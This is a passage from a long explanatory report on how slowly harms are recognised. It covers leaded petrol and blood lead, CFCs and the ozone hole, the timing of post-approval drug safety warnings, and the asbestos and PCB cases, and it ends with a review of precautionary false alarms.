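The reduction of lead in petrol became a natural experiment. A US national health survey took blood samples between 1976 and 1980, and over that time average blood lead fell 37 per cent, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely following the fall in the amount of lead sold in petrol. By 1988 to 1991 the average was 2.8, though part of this later decline came from food companies giving up lead solder in cans. The close match with petrol sales in the 1970s made it very hard to argue that exhaust contributed little to the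 lead in people's blood. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles on 1 January 1996, 73 years after they began.

### Estimates of the damage

In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or about 824 million points in total. They put the average loss at nearly 6 points for people born in the late 1960s, and calculated that more than 170 million Americans had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre as young children.

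The total depends on several assumptions. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers estimated earlier children's levels from the amount of leaded petrol sold. They then converted blood lead into IQ using results from studies such as Lanphear's, and assumed that the loss was permanent. If poverty explains part of the link between blood lead and IQ, the total is too high. Children also took in lead from paint, pipes and food, so petrol did not cause all of the loss.

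Estimates of other harms are less certain. A 2011 study attributed about 60 million crimes a year worldwide to leaded petrol, as well as 322 million lost IQ points and losses equal to 4 per cent of the world's economic output. But Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro reviewed the research on lead and crime in 2022 and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They estimated that falling lead levels explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the fall in American murders, much less than some earlier writers had claimed.

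In 2023 Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank estimated that lead from all sources caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and stroke in 2019. That was about six times the estimate from the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international project, which counted only deaths due to higher blood pressure. The new estimate also included other ways lead might damage the heart and arteries. Because the estimates differ so much, the number of deaths is still very uncertain, but the evidence that lead harms children's IQ is much firmer.

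### After 2021

Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, and the United Nations Environment Programme announced the end of its use the following month. Small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel. In 2022 American regulators and the aviation industry set a goal of replacing it by 2030.

In poorer countries, much of today's exposure comes from glazed pottery, metal cookware, contaminated spices, paint and the careless recycling of car batteries. In richer countries, old paint and water pipes are still important sources. Lead is an element, so it never breaks down. Petrol sold in the United States between 1926 and 1985 contained about 8 million tons of lead, and roughly three-quarters of that went into the air. Much of it settled in the soil beside busy roads, where children still play.

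## Atmospheric measurement: chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Doctors could look for the damage from lead in the workers and children who breathed it. The chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants that Midgley's team invented a few years later were harmless to breathe in ordinary amounts, so a study of exposed people would have found nothing. The evidence came from chemists who measured traces of the gases in the air and worked out where they would go.

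### The tests of 1930

Household refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride as the refrigerant, and a leak could poison a sleeping family. In 1929 doctors in Chicago described 29 people who had breathed methyl chloride from refrigerators, ten of whom died. In 1928 General Motors, which owned the large refrigerator maker Frigidaire, had asked Midgley to find a refrigerant that was neither flammable nor toxic.

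Midgley and his colleague Albert Henne started from the periodic table. Compounds tend to burn less readily towards the right of the table and to be less poisonous towards the top, and both trends led them to fluorine. Within days they had chosen dichlorodifluoromethane, now called CFC-12, in which one carbon atom holds two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. They made a few grams and let a guinea pig breathe the vapour, which did not harm it. The next guinea pig breathed vapour from a second batch and died. They had bought five bottles of one ingredient, and four of them contained an impurity that produced phosgene, a poison gas. Midgley wrote in 1937 that if he had opened one of those four first, he would probably have dropped the idea.

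The US Bureau of Mines, which had also tested leaded exhaust, kept dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs in air that was one-fifth CFC-12 for hours a day over about twelve weeks. The animals trembled but suffered no serious injury. At a chemists' meeting in April 1930, Midgley inhaled a lungful of the gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

These results were correct. CFC-12 doesn't burn, and people can safely breathe far more of it than a kitchen leak would release. But nobody asked what happened to the gas afterwards.

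The lower atmosphere removes most gases fairly quickly. Rain washes out those that dissolve in water, sunlight splits some, and hydroxyl radicals (very reactive fragments of water molecules) attack most of the rest. CFC-12 barely dissolves and doesn't react with hydroxyl, and the sunlight that reaches the ground lacks the short ultraviolet wavelengths that could break its bonds. The strong bonds that kept it from reacting in a guinea pig's lungs also keep it from reacting in the air. A molecule lasts about a century on average, and winds mix it through the whole atmosphere even though it is heavier than air. Eventually it drifts above most of the ozone layer, where there is enough short-wavelength ultraviolet light to break it up.

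A chemist in 1930 might have suspected that CFCs would persist because they are so inert, but could not have worked out the consequences. Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the ozone layer that year, and it involved only oxygen. Around 1950, chemists began to study how traces of other substances destroy ozone. No instrument could detect CFCs in open air until 1957, when the British scientist James Lovelock invented one.

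### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O3). Ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen (O2) into single atoms, which can join other O2 molecules to form ozone. Natural reactions destroy ozone at about the rate it forms, so the amount stays roughly steady. Chlorine from CFCs upsets this balance in three steps.

1. Short-wave ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom (Cl) off a CFC molecule.
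2. The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O3 → ClO + O2.
3. The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a single oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O2.

The chlorine atom can then start again at step 2, and early calculations suggested that it could destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it left the stratosphere. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked at between 3 and 4 parts per billion, while ozone reaches about 8,000 parts per billion. If each chlorine atom destroyed only one ozone molecule, the loss would be less than 0.05 per cent.

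Other reactions interrupt the cycle. A chlorine atom may react with methane to form hydrogen chloride, or chlorine monoxide may combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate. Chemists call these two compounds reservoirs because they hold chlorine in forms that do not attack ozone. Until 1985 chemists believed that the reservoirs contained most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere, and that it would therefore do little harm there.

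### From a tracer of haze to a warning

Lovelock began measuring CFCs to find out whether the summer haze over western Ireland was pollution from the European continent. CFCs do not occur naturally, so air that contained them must have passed over industrial areas. He found CFC-11, a close relative of CFC-12, in the hazy air, but also in clean air off the Atlantic.

In late 1971 Lovelock put his instrument on the research ship *Shackleton*, which sailed from Britain to Antarctica and back. He found CFC-11 everywhere along the route, at an average of about 50 parts per trillion. Across the whole atmosphere, that amounted to roughly all the CFC-11 that industry had ever made, so almost nothing was removing it. When Lovelock and two colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 1973, they wrote that the gases presented "no conceivable hazard", which was right as a judgement about breathing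 them at 50 parts per trillion.

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard of Lovelock's measurements in 1972 and wondered where the gas would go. Late in 1973 he gave the question to Mario Molina, who had just joined his group. They worked through every process that might remove CFCs from the lower atmosphere and found none that removed a significant amount. Only the stratosphere was left, and the chlorine cycle there followed from reaction rates that chemists had already measured. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had independently described the same cycle while studying rocket exhaust.

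Molina and Rowland published their warning in *Nature* in June 1974, before anyone had measured CFCs, chlorine monoxide or a loss of ozone in the stratosphere. They estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Industry was then making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year, so the amount in the air would keep rising for decades even if production stayed level.

Balloon measurements soon confirmed parts of the theory. In 1975 they showed CFCs in the stratosphere at concentrations that fell with height much as the theory predicted, and within two years instruments had also detected chlorine monoxide there. It was much harder to determine how much ozone would disappear. The table gives successive estimates of the eventual global loss if companies kept releasing CFCs at about the then-current rate.

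| Year | Source | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Rowland and Molina | 7 to 13 per cent |
| 1976 | US National Academy of Sciences | about 7 per cent |
| 1979 | US National Academy of Sciences | about 16 per cent |
| 1982 | US National Academy of Sciences | 5 to 9 per cent |
| 1984 | US National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 4 per cent |

Estimates of ozone loss changed mainly because laboratories remeasured the reaction rates. Anyone who followed the estimates from 1979 to 1984 would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

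The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had banned most CFC aerosol sprays by about 1980 on the basis of the theory alone, but the use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning kept growing. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded gasoline fifty years earlier.

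### Halley Bay, 1985

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay since 1957. Its instrument compared the strength of two ultraviolet wavelengths in sunlight, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly. The results are in Dobson units, and 100 units are equivalent to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level (NOAA, 2026).

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in *Nature* that average October ozone over Halley Bay, Antarctica, had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. About a third of the springtime ozone had disappeared, most of it within about ten years. Models at the time predicted a loss of a few per cent over most of a century.

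The three men had noticed the low readings several years earlier but doubted them, because their instrument was old and NASA had reported nothing unusual from its satellite, which measured ozone over the whole planet. They brought in a newer instrument, which gave the same result. The satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged anything below 180 units as a probable error, and NASA's scientists were still working out what to make of the flagged data. In Japan, Shigeru Chubachi had found very low ozone over the Syowa station in 1982 and presented his results at a conference in 1984, where they attracted little attention.

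Farman's team could recognise the loss because they had 27 years of readings from Halley Bay, which the Survey had started long before anyone worried about CFCs. The earlier readings showed the normal level of ozone, whereas Patterson had needed Greenland ice to find out the normal level of lead.

### What the models lacked

For about two years scientists disagreed about the cause. Some thought changing winds were bringing up ozone-poor air from below, others blamed nitrogen compounds produced by high solar activity, and others suspected chlorine. The chlorine theory was hard to accept because the hole lay between about 12 and 22 kilometres up, where single oxygen atoms are so scarce that step 3 of the cycle could hardly run, and because most of the chlorine was supposed to be in the reservoirs.

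Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Rowland and Donald Wuebbles suggested an answer in 1986. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets colder than about −78°C and thin clouds of ice and nitric acid form. The two reservoir compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles: HCl + ClONO2 → Cl2 + HNO3. The chlorine gas (Cl2) collects through the polar night. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, and nearly all the chlorine attacks ozone at once.

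Luisa and Mario Molina then found an ozone-destroying cycle that doesn't need single oxygen atoms. Two ClO molecules join, and sunlight splits the pair, freeing both chlorine atoms. Because the cycle needs two ClO molecules, its speed rises with the square of their concentration, so twice as much ClO destroys ozone four times as fast. This helps explain why decades of steady build-up produced little visible change and then a collapse.

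The cloud particles also take up nitric acid, and the larger ones fall out of the stratosphere. This removes nitrogen that would otherwise bind the chlorine in inactive compounds again. Ozone destruction continues until spring warmth breaks up the polar vortex and outside air flows in.

The competing theories implied different things about the air inside the hole. In 1986 Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo Station, where ground instruments measured about a hundred times as much ClO in the lower stratosphere as the old models predicted. A year later NASA flew a research aircraft from southern Chile into the hole. In late August it measured high ClO inside the vortex and ozone still close to normal. By mid-September more than half of the ozone at that height had gone, and it had dropped exactly where ClO rose, a match that winds could not have produced. The best-known of these flights took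 place on 16 September 1987, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

Molina and Rowland correctly identified chlorofluorocarbons as a danger to the ozone layer, but later models misjudged where the damage would be worst, how fast it would come and how large it would be locally. The models were closer on the size of the global average loss, because most of the world lacks the polar stratospheric clouds that speed up ozone destruction. By the early 1990s ozone outside the polar regions was about 5 per cent below its earlier level, partly because of the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991. That was close to the eventual loss the models had forecast, but it happened within about fifteen years.

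### Bromine, and a world without the treaty

Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist, shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland. In his Nobel lecture he asked what would have happened if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones. Atom for atom, he said, bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone, because its reservoir compounds break down quickly in sunlight and it can destroy ozone without ice clouds or polar night. Crutzen concluded that a catastrophic ozone hole would have formed everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists had the knowledge or the instruments to identify the cause. Since nobody before 1974 had considered what chlorine or bromine might do in the atmosphere, he thought that "mankind has been extremely lucky".

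It is hard to say how lucky the choice of chlorine over bromine was. The chemical industry had some reason to prefer chlorine, since bromine costs more and many bromine compounds break down before they reach the stratosphere. But manufacturers did sell halon-1301, a bromine compound that lasts for decades, for fire extinguishers and some low-temperature refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol rates it as ten times as harmful to ozone, tonne for tonne, as CFC-11. It would also have passed Midgley's tests, since it is non-flammable and has very low toxicity.

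Paul Newman and colleagues (*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, 2009) simulated a world in which CFC production grew by 3 per cent a year from the 1970s. In the simulation, 17 per cent of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar ozone holes lasted all year. The tropical lower stratosphere changed little until about 2053, when it became cold enough for the reactions that destroy ozone over Antarctica. Ozone there then fell almost to zero within five years. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet light had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

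The later part of this simulation is more an upper limit than a forecast, because people would surely have acted once they began to sunburn much faster in summer. By then, however, the atmosphere would have held enough chlorine to last several decades. The tropical ozone collapse is more instructive, because a monitoring station at the equator would have measured nothing alarming in the lower stratosphere for seventy years.

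### Checking the treaty against the air

The 1987 treaty only required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have stopped atmospheric chlorine from increasing. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning outside the Antarctic, and within days DuPont said it would phase out CFCs. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990 and brought it forward in 1992. Industrial countries had to stop production by 1996, and developing countries, helped by a fund that richer countries pay into, by 2010. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty, reports that governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on US$695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, almost half of it left over from earlier years.

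Countries report their own production, and atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. If chemists know how long a gas lasts in the atmosphere, they can calculate global emissions from its concentration. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues found that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, mostly to two provinces. They could not locate the rest because much of the world is too far from a monitoring station. By 2019 emissions had dropped again.

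Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, an ozone-depleting solvent, were also higher than known sources could explain. Permitted releases ended in 2010, yet Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) show in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that several tens of thousands of tonnes still escaped each year up to 2023. The unexplained part came from factories that use the gas as a raw material, or feedstock, a use the treaty exempts.

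The negotiators' figure of 0.5 per cent for feedstock emissions dated from the early 1990s and applied to well-designed, well-managed plants. Later atmospheric measurements pointed to between 2 and 4 per cent for most feedstocks. Reimann and colleagues use 3.6 per cent, made up of 2.5 per cent during production, 0.5 per cent in distribution and 0.6 per cent when factories convert the feedstock into other products. For carbon tetrachloride they use 4.3 per cent.

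Reimann and colleagues estimate that chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes would fall to the 1980 level in 2065 if no feedstock leaked. With the 0.5 per cent leakage that negotiators expected, the recovery would take only one year longer, so leaving feedstocks out of the treaty would have been a sensible simplification. Leakier plants and much greater use together add about seven more years. The delay could be longer, because they assume that growth in most feedstocks stops after 2034. If all feedstocks kept growing until 2050 at the pace of the past decade, the delay would be well over ten years. If the leak rate for halon-1301 were 26 per cent, as one estimate suggests, that would add another four years.

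The WMO's date of 2040 is much earlier because it is for ozone itself, while Reimann and colleagues track the chemicals that destroy ozone. Carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, so ozone can return to its 1980 level while chlorine is still above its own 1980 level. Greenhouse gases also change how air circulates in the stratosphere.

Governments postponed a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that covers treaty talks. A year later in Kigali, they discussed the gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes from chemical plants, and asked scientists for more analysis. They also considered adding monitoring stations in regions that have few, mostly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them.

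### A small hole and a large one

Scientists define the ozone hole as the area where the ozone layer is thinner than 220 Dobson units. It averaged 18.7 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October 2025, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). NOAA's figure for the same weeks of 2026 is 25 million, a third larger.

Montzka says in IT-Online's report that ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been about 2.6 to 5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine had still been at its 2000 level. By that estimate, the weather changed the hole's size more in a single year (6.3 million square kilometres) than the fall in chlorine has since 2000.

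The area of the hole also does not show how much ozone has been lost within it. The lowest reading above the South Pole in 2026 was 105 units, and NOAA notes that the depletion was less severe than in the record years. Newsbomb's *Η τρύπα του όζοντος το 2026 και η πορεία προς το 2060* (2026) reports European Space Agency figures in which the hole was about 31 per cent larger than the average of the past two decades, but the severity of the loss was close to average. The WMO (2026) reports that the mass of missing ozone reached 36.7 million tonnes in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010.

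Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, separated recovery from weather by using the whole pattern of ozone change instead of one number. Falling chlorine should restore ozone at particular heights and in particular months, while a warm or windy year leaves a different pattern. They used climate models to work out both patterns and compared them with satellite records that began in 2005. With data up to 2018, they could attribute the recovery to the decline in ozone-depleting substances with 95 per cent confidence. Chlorine over the Antarctic had peaked around 2000, so scientists needed about 18 years of change to detect the improvement formally, even with satellites and a clear idea of what to look for.

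Chlorine took about 25 years to fall a third of the way back to its earlier level. At that pace the other two-thirds would take another 50 years, until about 2075. This estimate is cruder than those from the models, but it agrees with the later of them, the 2070s. Because the ozone hole varies so much from year to year, nobody will be able to identify the year of recovery until well after it has passed.

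According to NOAA, the 2026 *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, whose executive summary is already out, also covers stratospheric aerosol injection. This is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Like ice clouds, particles provide surfaces on which chlorine can change from stable compounds into forms that destroy ozone, which is partly why ozone fell after Mount Pinatubo erupted. Unlike with CFCs, chemists are studying the reaction before anyone has released the material on a large scale.

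### The replacements

The first substitutes were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain chlorine but have a hydrogen atom that hydroxyl can attack, so most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) came next. They contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a, the usual gas in car air conditioning from the 1990s, warms the planet about 1,500 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. CFC-12 causes several times more warming than HFC-134a, so the switch still helped the climate, but the use of air conditioning was growing fast. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid between 0.3 and 0.5°C of warming by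 2100.

Chemists then designed hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) to break down quickly. These molecules have a double bond between two carbon atoms, which hydroxyl attacks within days. HFO-1234yf lasts less than two weeks in the air, compared with about 14 years for HFC-134a, and is now the standard refrigerant in new European cars. The double bond also makes HFO-1234yf mildly flammable, a property that Midgley had set out to eliminate.

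Nearly all of the HFO-1234yf that escapes turns into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain carries into rivers, lakes and groundwater. No known natural process breaks TFA down there at a useful rate, and ordinary water treatment doesn't remove it. The UN's panel on environmental effects has judged the risk minimal at the levels it expects this century. Other researchers argue that regulators shouldn't wait for a substance that only accumulates to reach a harmful level before limiting it. German authorities have proposed that the European Union classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, because rabbits given high doses had young with malformations. Present levels in water are far lower than those doses, so the disagreement is mostly about build-up.

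HFOs still harm the ozone layer indirectly, because factories make several of them from carbon tetrachloride, which destroys ozone when it leaks. These leaks are the largest single cause of the seven-year delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Reimann and colleagues expect production of carbon tetrachloride for use as a feedstock to grow by about 4 per cent a year until 2034, mainly to supply HFO plants.

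## Surveys of many products: how long harms take to surface

Leaded petrol, CFCs and rofecoxib are well known because they went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often inventions go wrong or how long the damage usually takes to appear. To measure either, researchers have to start from a full list of products, including those that did no harm, and follow them all. Prescription drugs come closest to allowing this, because regulators record the date of every approval and publish the serious warnings they add later.

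### American drugs, 1975 to 1999

In *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (2002), Lasser, Allen and colleagues followed the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999. They searched 26 annual editions of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, the usual American handbook of drug labels, for boxed warnings added after a drug's first listing. A boxed warning is the most prominent kind the FDA requires, and usually concerns death or serious injury. They also counted drugs that companies withdrew for safety reasons.

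By 2000, 45 of the 548 drugs had gained a boxed warning and 16 had been withdrawn, five of them after a boxed warning, for a total of 56 drugs, or 10.2 per cent. Because many of the drugs had been on sale for only a few years, Lasser and colleagues used the Kaplan-Meier method, which allows for different lengths of follow-up. They estimated that a drug had a 20 per cent chance of gaining a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years.

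A small example shows why the estimate is so much higher. Suppose that of 100 drugs, 50 have been on sale for 20 years and 50 for five. In their first five years, two drugs in each half receive a warning. Of the 48 older drugs that remain, six receive one in the next 15 years. Ten drugs have then received a warning, so the raw share is 10 per cent. A drug has a 96 per cent chance of avoiding a warning in its first five years and, if it does, a 42 in 48 chance of avoiding one in the next 15. Multiplying the two gives an 84 per cent chance of avoiding a warning for 20 years, so the 20-year risk is 16 per cent.

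The method assumes that newer drugs will fare as the older ones did. A later paper by Lasser's team, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), found that drugs approved after a 1992 law meant to speed up FDA reviews had 26.7 new boxed warnings and withdrawals per 100 drugs, compared with 21.2 for earlier drugs. The newer drugs may have been riskier, or the FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings.

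Half of the changes in the 2002 survey came within seven years of approval, and half of the withdrawals came within two. A drug can reach many people even in two years. Nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of the five drugs that companies withdrew between September 1997 and September 1998, three of which had been on sale for less than two years.

The FDA said the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002). Some of the warnings do seem minor, such as the one that the oral form of ganciclovir, an antiviral, worked less well than the intravenous form. But Lasser and colleagues left out ordinary label warnings and companies' letters to doctors, so they also missed some real harms.

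### What the delays measure

Six of the drugs that gained boxed warnings were ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure and can injure an unborn child. For all six, the warning about pregnancy dates from the 1993 edition of the handbook. Captopril had been approved 11.7 years earlier and benazepril 1.5 years earlier. The harm took no longer to develop with captopril, but its recorded delay was longer because it was an older drug when doctors recognised a problem with the whole class.

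Other delays were also much longer than the harms take to develop. Midazolam, a sedative, can stop a patient's breathing within minutes, but its boxed warning came three years after approval. Terfenadine, a hay fever drug, can disturb the heartbeat when patients take it with certain other medicines. Its warning came 8.7 years after approval and its withdrawal came after 12.8 years. Only three of the 16 withdrawals took more than five years, and all three involved interactions with other medicines, which trials in carefully selected patients can easily miss.

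The survey mostly measured how long it took to detect harms that develop fairly quickly but are uncommon or hard to attribute to a drug, as with rofecoxib. Lasser and colleagues don't list cancer as the reason for any new warning or withdrawal. Perhaps none of the 548 drugs caused cancer, but the survey could hardly have detected it if one had. If a drug like diethylstilbestrol had been approved in 1990, it would still have had a clean record in 2000.

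If the FDA had approved drugs at a steady rate, only about two-fifths of them would have been on sale for 15 years by 2000, and one-fifth for 20 years. A harm that always surfaced after 15 years would have appeared in only two-fifths of the drugs that carried it. The Kaplan-Meier method can correct for this as long as some drugs have been followed long enough. It can't account for a harm that surfaces after 30 years, because nobody had followed any of the drugs for that long.

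### Later surveys

In 2017 Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and their colleagues published a survey of all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They tracked these products until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports 123 safety events, which affected 32 per cent of the products. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years. According to the researchers' paper, as reported in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

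The most recent survey, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, based on surrogate measures such as tumour shrinkage. By April 2025, 36 of them had a new safety action, at a median of 2.2 years.

The table also includes the 2014 update by Lasser's team, with figures from The Hospitalist.

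| Published | Drugs | Events counted | Share affected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 548, approved 1975–1999 | Boxed warnings, withdrawals | 20% within 25 years (estimate) | Half of events within 7 years |
| 2014 | 748, approved 1975–2009 | Boxed warnings, withdrawals | 15% with boxed warnings, 4% withdrawn | Half of boxed warnings after 12 years |
| 2017 | 222, approved 2001–2010 | Also FDA safety communications | 31% within 10 years | Median 4.2 years to first event |
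| 2026 | 52 cancer drugs, approved 2011–2020 | Also ordinary new warnings | 69% by April 2025 | Median 2.2 years to first event |

The shares are not evidence that drugs are getting more dangerous. Safety communications, which Lasser and colleagues did not count, made up 59 of the 123 events in the 2017 survey, and only three events were withdrawals. In the cancer survey, 33 of the 36 affected drugs had new ordinary warnings, while six gained a boxed warning and two were withdrawn for safety reasons. Withdrawals are also an unreliable measure. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, a 2006 working paper, argues that they are rare and depend on more than a drug's safety.

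The delays in the table are also hard to compare. Minor warnings probably come sooner than boxed ones, and a survey that ends after 14 years cannot include a 20-year delay. That is partly why the median was longest in the survey that went back furthest and covered the most years. Slow side effects of cancer drugs can also go unseen because many patients die of their disease before the effects could appear.

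Closer study may uncover more harm. Mooghali and colleagues also found that 12 of the 13 drugs for which the FDA required follow-up studies with safety analyses later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. But the FDA may have required these analyses for the drugs it was most worried about, and 13 is a small number.

### Asbestos and PCBs

Outside medicine, hardly anyone keeps a complete list of products with their release dates. The fullest record is the two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*. The 2001 volume has 14 case histories, on subjects from fisheries and X-rays to MTBE, a petrol additive that replaced lead.

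Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* describes one of the longest delays in the collection. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who said that nine colleagues from the same workroom had died at about thirty, a claim nobody checked. Murray added that factories now took more trouble over dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases.

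The first proper health study of asbestos workers, in 1930, covered 363 people. Of those employed for at least 20 years, 66 per cent had asbestosis, while none of those employed for less than four years did. A four-year trial on these workers would therefore have found no cases. The 66 per cent was probably too low, because the researchers examined only current employees and missed anyone who had become too ill to work. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, but they covered only part of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years.

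The cancers caused by asbestos took longer to recognise. In 1955 Richard Doll found that workers with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa traced 45 of 47 mesothelioma cases to earlier exposure, including those of people who had played on mine waste as children. The exposure could be as short as a few months, and the disease appeared about 40 years later on average.

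The industry could also argue that conditions had improved, an obstacle that Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Anyone exposed long enough to fall ill had started work when the air was dustier, so nobody could prove the present level dangerous for another 20 to 40 years. Murray's remark in 1906 was an early version of this argument, and the same argument appeared in a 1964 study of one British factory.

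A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented 34,000 of the 52,600 asbestos cases expected in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. Most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma by 1965. Greenpeace had an interest in a high estimate, but an earlier ban would almost certainly have reduced the number of cases.

PCBs are oily chlorinated chemicals that manufacturers sold from 1929, mainly as insulating fluids for electrical equipment. In 1937 researchers at Harvard reported liver damage in rats exposed to them. Most accounts date the environmental warning to 1966, when the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen found PCBs in fish and eagles. The United States ended production in 1979. The European Environment Agency lists PCBs and asbestos among the cases where decision-makers effectively ignored even "loud and late" warnings.

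| Hazard | First warning | Action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, lung scarring (UK) | 1898, factory inspector | 1931, limited dust rules | 33 years |
| Asbestos, lung scarring (UK) | 1898, factory inspector | 1999, ban | 101 years |
| Asbestos, mesothelioma (UK) | 1960, South African cases | 1999, ban | 39 years |
| PCBs (US) | 1937, rat experiments | 1979, end of production | 42 years |
| PCBs (US) | 1966, found in wildlife | 1979, end of production | 13 years |
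| CFCs | 1974, theory | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 years |

The gap for PCBs shrinks from 42 years to 13 if we count from the second warning, and the gap for asbestos triples if we count until a ban. The gap also varies between countries that had the same evidence. The United States stopped farmers from giving diethylstilbestrol to beef cattle nearly ten years before the European Community did.

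### How the agency chose its cases

The European Environment Agency picked its 14 cases from well-known hazards whose effects were clear enough to judge how governments had responded. That suits a book of lessons, but it excludes harms that nobody has found yet and feared products that turned out to be safe. An average of the gaps in the table would describe only well-known failures.

Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, whose team discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs, and Morris Greenberg had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The agency acknowledges this. The authors knew the history unusually well, but they were also judging how others had responded to their own and their colleagues' warnings.

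In 2001 the agency tried to include false alarms and invited industry representatives to suggest some. They pointed to a book with about 25. The agency offered to print the strongest half dozen, but the people who had recommended the book did not take up the offer.

### Alarms that proved false

Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 supposed false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of the 2013 volume. They took the cases from critics' books, websites and interviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 to 95 per cent, that the risk was not real.

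About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. Another third were undecided. In other cases no regulator had acted, critics had looked at only one of several risks, or the precaution had created a new risk of its own. Four were left:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return in force.
- In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
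- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to apply to people.
- From the late 1960s the FDA held back approvals for irradiating food, which later reviews found safe to eat.

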